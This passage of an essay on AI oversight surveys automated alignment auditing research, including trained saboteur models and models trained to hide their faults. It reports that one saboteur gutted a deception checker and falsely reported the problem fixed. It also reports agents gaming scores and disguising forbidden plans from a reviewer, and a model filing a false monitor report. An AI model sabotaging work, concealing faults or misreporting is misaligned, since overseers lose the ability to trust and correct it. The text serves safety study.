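Hubinger's work clearly builds on Christiano's. He wrote the 2019 post as part of research at OpenAI that Christiano mentored, and the ideas of searching for bad inputs and describing them both came from Christiano. The 2020 overview cites Christiano's essays on strong HCH and on universality within HCH, citing the second for ways to deal with people in the tree who carry out a misaligned policy. Its acknowledgements also list Saunders and Shah, who had both taken part in the arguments about HCH.

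The evidence supports descent from HCH and universality, but only a resemblance to Ought's reflection and edits and other designs in which people inspect and rewrite workspaces. The overview cites neither Ought's taxonomy nor meta-execution, though Hubinger may have read them, and ideas travelled easily among people who worked together.

The two kinds of inspection are still closely alike in how they repair faults. To keep the overseer ahead, Hubinger proposed saving the model at many points during training. If an inspection finds a fault, an older version helps the human search the saved copies for the point where the fault entered, and training resumes from just before it. With 1,000 saved versions, a search that halves the range each time takes about ten inspections. The bridge inspector also traced the fault to its source and had later work redone, but she could leave the branch on the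 new bridge alone, whereas the developers lose everything the model learned after the chosen point.

### Auditors that search for a hidden fault

Nobody seems to have run either scheme as described, with a human and copies of the model overseeing each round of amplification. Researchers have instead built automated auditors, language models with tools for investigating another model, usually after its training. Hubinger helped write two of the reports on them, which shows his continued interest but doesn't show that the tree designs shaped the work.

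Most of these studies use an auditing game, in which one team deliberately gives a model a fault and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The March 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* introduced the method, with human teams investigating a model trained to pursue a concealed goal. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds and which tools help.

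*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes three such auditors at Anthropic. The first could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In the game with the concealed goal, it succeeded 13 per cent of the time. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so the team ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

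The improvement is real, but perhaps smaller than it seems. If each copy independently succeeded 13 per cent of the time, at least one of four would find the goal 43 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten would find it 75 per cent of the time. Either the copies tended to fail together, or the agent that read their findings didn't always recognise the right one.

The second auditor built tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88 per cent of runs its test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of its failures were on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found seven of ten implanted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. Marks and colleagues had used the concealed-goal game while developing the first auditor,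 so its score on that game may be unrepresentative.

### A blind audit of five models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a process closer to the audits Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two models without that training. An automated auditor called Petri, which invents scenarios for a model and scores its behavior, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

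He classified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. He gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97 per cent chance of being one, and each of the others a less than 50 per cent chance. In one transcript, a saboteur had to fix a memory problem that kept crashing a program that checks AI output for signs of deception. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

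Petri alone exposed only one of the three, even though its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. The overall report left out those summaries, and averaging hid the high scores. If five transcripts in 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3, the five raise the overall average by less than 0.02. The person at the top of an answer-only tree has the same difficulty when somebody below her knows about a problem but the reports that reach her leave it out. The human auditor succeeded by opening the highest-scoring transcripts himself. He had two hours for the whole set, or at most three and a half seconds per transcript, so he needed the scores to choose which ones to open.

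The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and some of their written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. But the two ordinary models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues said that the saboteurs would otherwise have been trivial to find.

### When the model will not confess

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to conceal their faults. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret loyalty. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. This gave 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

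An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses and counted as successful if any was right, which is a generous rule. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37 per cent of the time. With the best tools, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts and collect the replies, it succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time.

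Tools that look inside the model were less useful overall, and helped mainly with the easier targets. In one of the striking exceptions, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity) raised the success rate from zero to 88 per cent on a group of models that opposed AI regulation. But auditors often did no better with a tool even when it had already found good evidence. They used it a few times and went back to conversation, or pursued false leads. Sometimes they saw the behaviour but mistook it for an incidental habit. So access to the weights doesn't yet give an inspector what Hubinger's overseer needs, and part of the shortfall comes from the inspector's reasoning rather than her tools.

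The study also bears on the obscure dangerous model in the earlier table. Before concealment training, the models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour on 51 per cent of test questions. After the more effective concealment training, they admitted it on about 2 per cent but still had it. Training can therefore change what a model reveals to an inspector without removing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues aimed for that outcome, so the result doesn't show how often a penalty meant to remove a fault would only hide it.

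### Researchers that change the model

After an auditor finds a fault, someone still has to correct it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to improve the behavior of models by changing them. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

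For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

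The scoring discouraged narrow fixes. For each test b, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed(b) = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They then took the geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on each of three tests scores 0.6, while one that closes 90 per cent on two and none on the third scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

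For all ten failures, the leading method improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, the retrained models scored better than the originals for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single test, the improvement did not generalise. This fits Hubinger's worry about overfitting, and suggests that an overseer should judge a model in several ways and keep some of them out of training.

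The team also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck.

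Another experiment is closer to Hubinger's arrangement because the repairing model was slightly less capable than the one it repaired. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data. The best had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the gap between the repaired and released versions could be larger in behaviour the audit did not cover.

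In these experiments, people had already named the fault and chosen the tests for it. The agents improved what the tests measured without having to discover what was wrong, and nobody had to find the cause in the weights. It is as if the bridge inspector had been told "Replies should answer the question" and had retrained every node until its replies did. Such retraining may be very useful, but it wouldn't help with a fault that nobody had thought to test for. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

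In March 2026, Anthropic announced A3, an agent that repairs safety failures with little human involvement. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes something closer to editing a single transcript. Suppose a doctor sees that a model has attributed a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because of an assumption that doesn't apply to the patient. An agent would find the part of the model responsible, compare several ways of changing it, make a permanent change and then check for side effects, such as the model no longer suggesting iron deficiency when it is likely. The proposal is a research agenda, not a working system. The correction would affect every later patient, which makes it both attractive and risky.

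### An overseer made from the thing she oversees

Hubinger's overseer depends on the model for help, so a faulty model may give her faulty advice about itself. He called this the recursion problem, and separated it from whether a healthy overseer could repair a faulty model. A tree of copies has a similar weakness, since an argument that deceives one copy of Hugh tends to deceive the next. But a copy of Hugh who inspects a transcript is at least reading another copy's day of work, whereas a model that helps inspect its own weights already has whatever fault the overseer is looking for.

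Hubinger gave several reasons for hope. A human remains in charge, at least at first, and a human with a model should be more capable and better behaved than the model alone. The scheme also only has to keep training from reaching a model that its overseer can't handle, rather than fix every bad model. Using an older version of the model as the overseer's assistant makes this easier.

An older version helps only with faults that arose after it was saved. If the model learned a misleading way of framing problems in its first round, because the human thinks that way too, every saved copy will have it, so the search will find no clean version. By the standard of imitation, the framing would even be a success. Steiner's attractors seem most likely to survive the change from transcripts to weights in cases like this.

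There is a little evidence about overseers that share a design with what they oversee. Of the 1,601 methods that the automated researchers produced, Chen and colleagues classed 39, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No cheating method became a reported result. However, the monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed the suspected cases were also Claude Opus 4.8. If the agents cheated in ways that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise as cheating, the count would omit those cases, just as ten readings by copies of Hugh can leave the same five transcripts unflagged.

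The human's assistants also form a group, and groups may behave differently from their members. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The critics of Christiano's "bureaucracy" feared this, although the AI teams were solving problems rather than inspecting a model.

An honest overseer can still go wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of the work involves judgments that are hard to check, and the agents and their human reviewers may miss the same mistakes. The developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. A good score on ten known failures wouldn't protect against this, because the error could be in how those failures were chosen.

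### Planted faults and natural ones

Almost all of the success rates were measured on faults that researchers had planted. Like errors planted in agents' logs, these may be easier to find than natural faults. Marks and colleagues warned that implanted behaviours might be unrepresentative, and *AuditBench* reports that the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from conversations. If the method of planting matters that much, success rates on planted faults are weak evidence about natural ones.

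The bias could run the other way in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to keep quiet, and a natural fault might come without such training. Auditors have also found behaviour that nobody planted. The third of Anthropic's 2025 auditors uncovered what the company's report on Claude 4 calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a name that suggests the kind of self-sustaining pattern Steiner described. Anthropic has since used automated auditors on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in a joint exercise with OpenAI. But nobody has a full list of natural faults, so finding some doesn't show how many remain.

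The blind audit included one probable natural fault. One of the two ordinary models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. The auditor noticed it and looked for more examples, but couldn't confirm any. He was right that the model was not one of the trained saboteurs, and under the rules of the game he had nothing more to find. In a real audit, somebody would have had to work out whether that single report was an accident.
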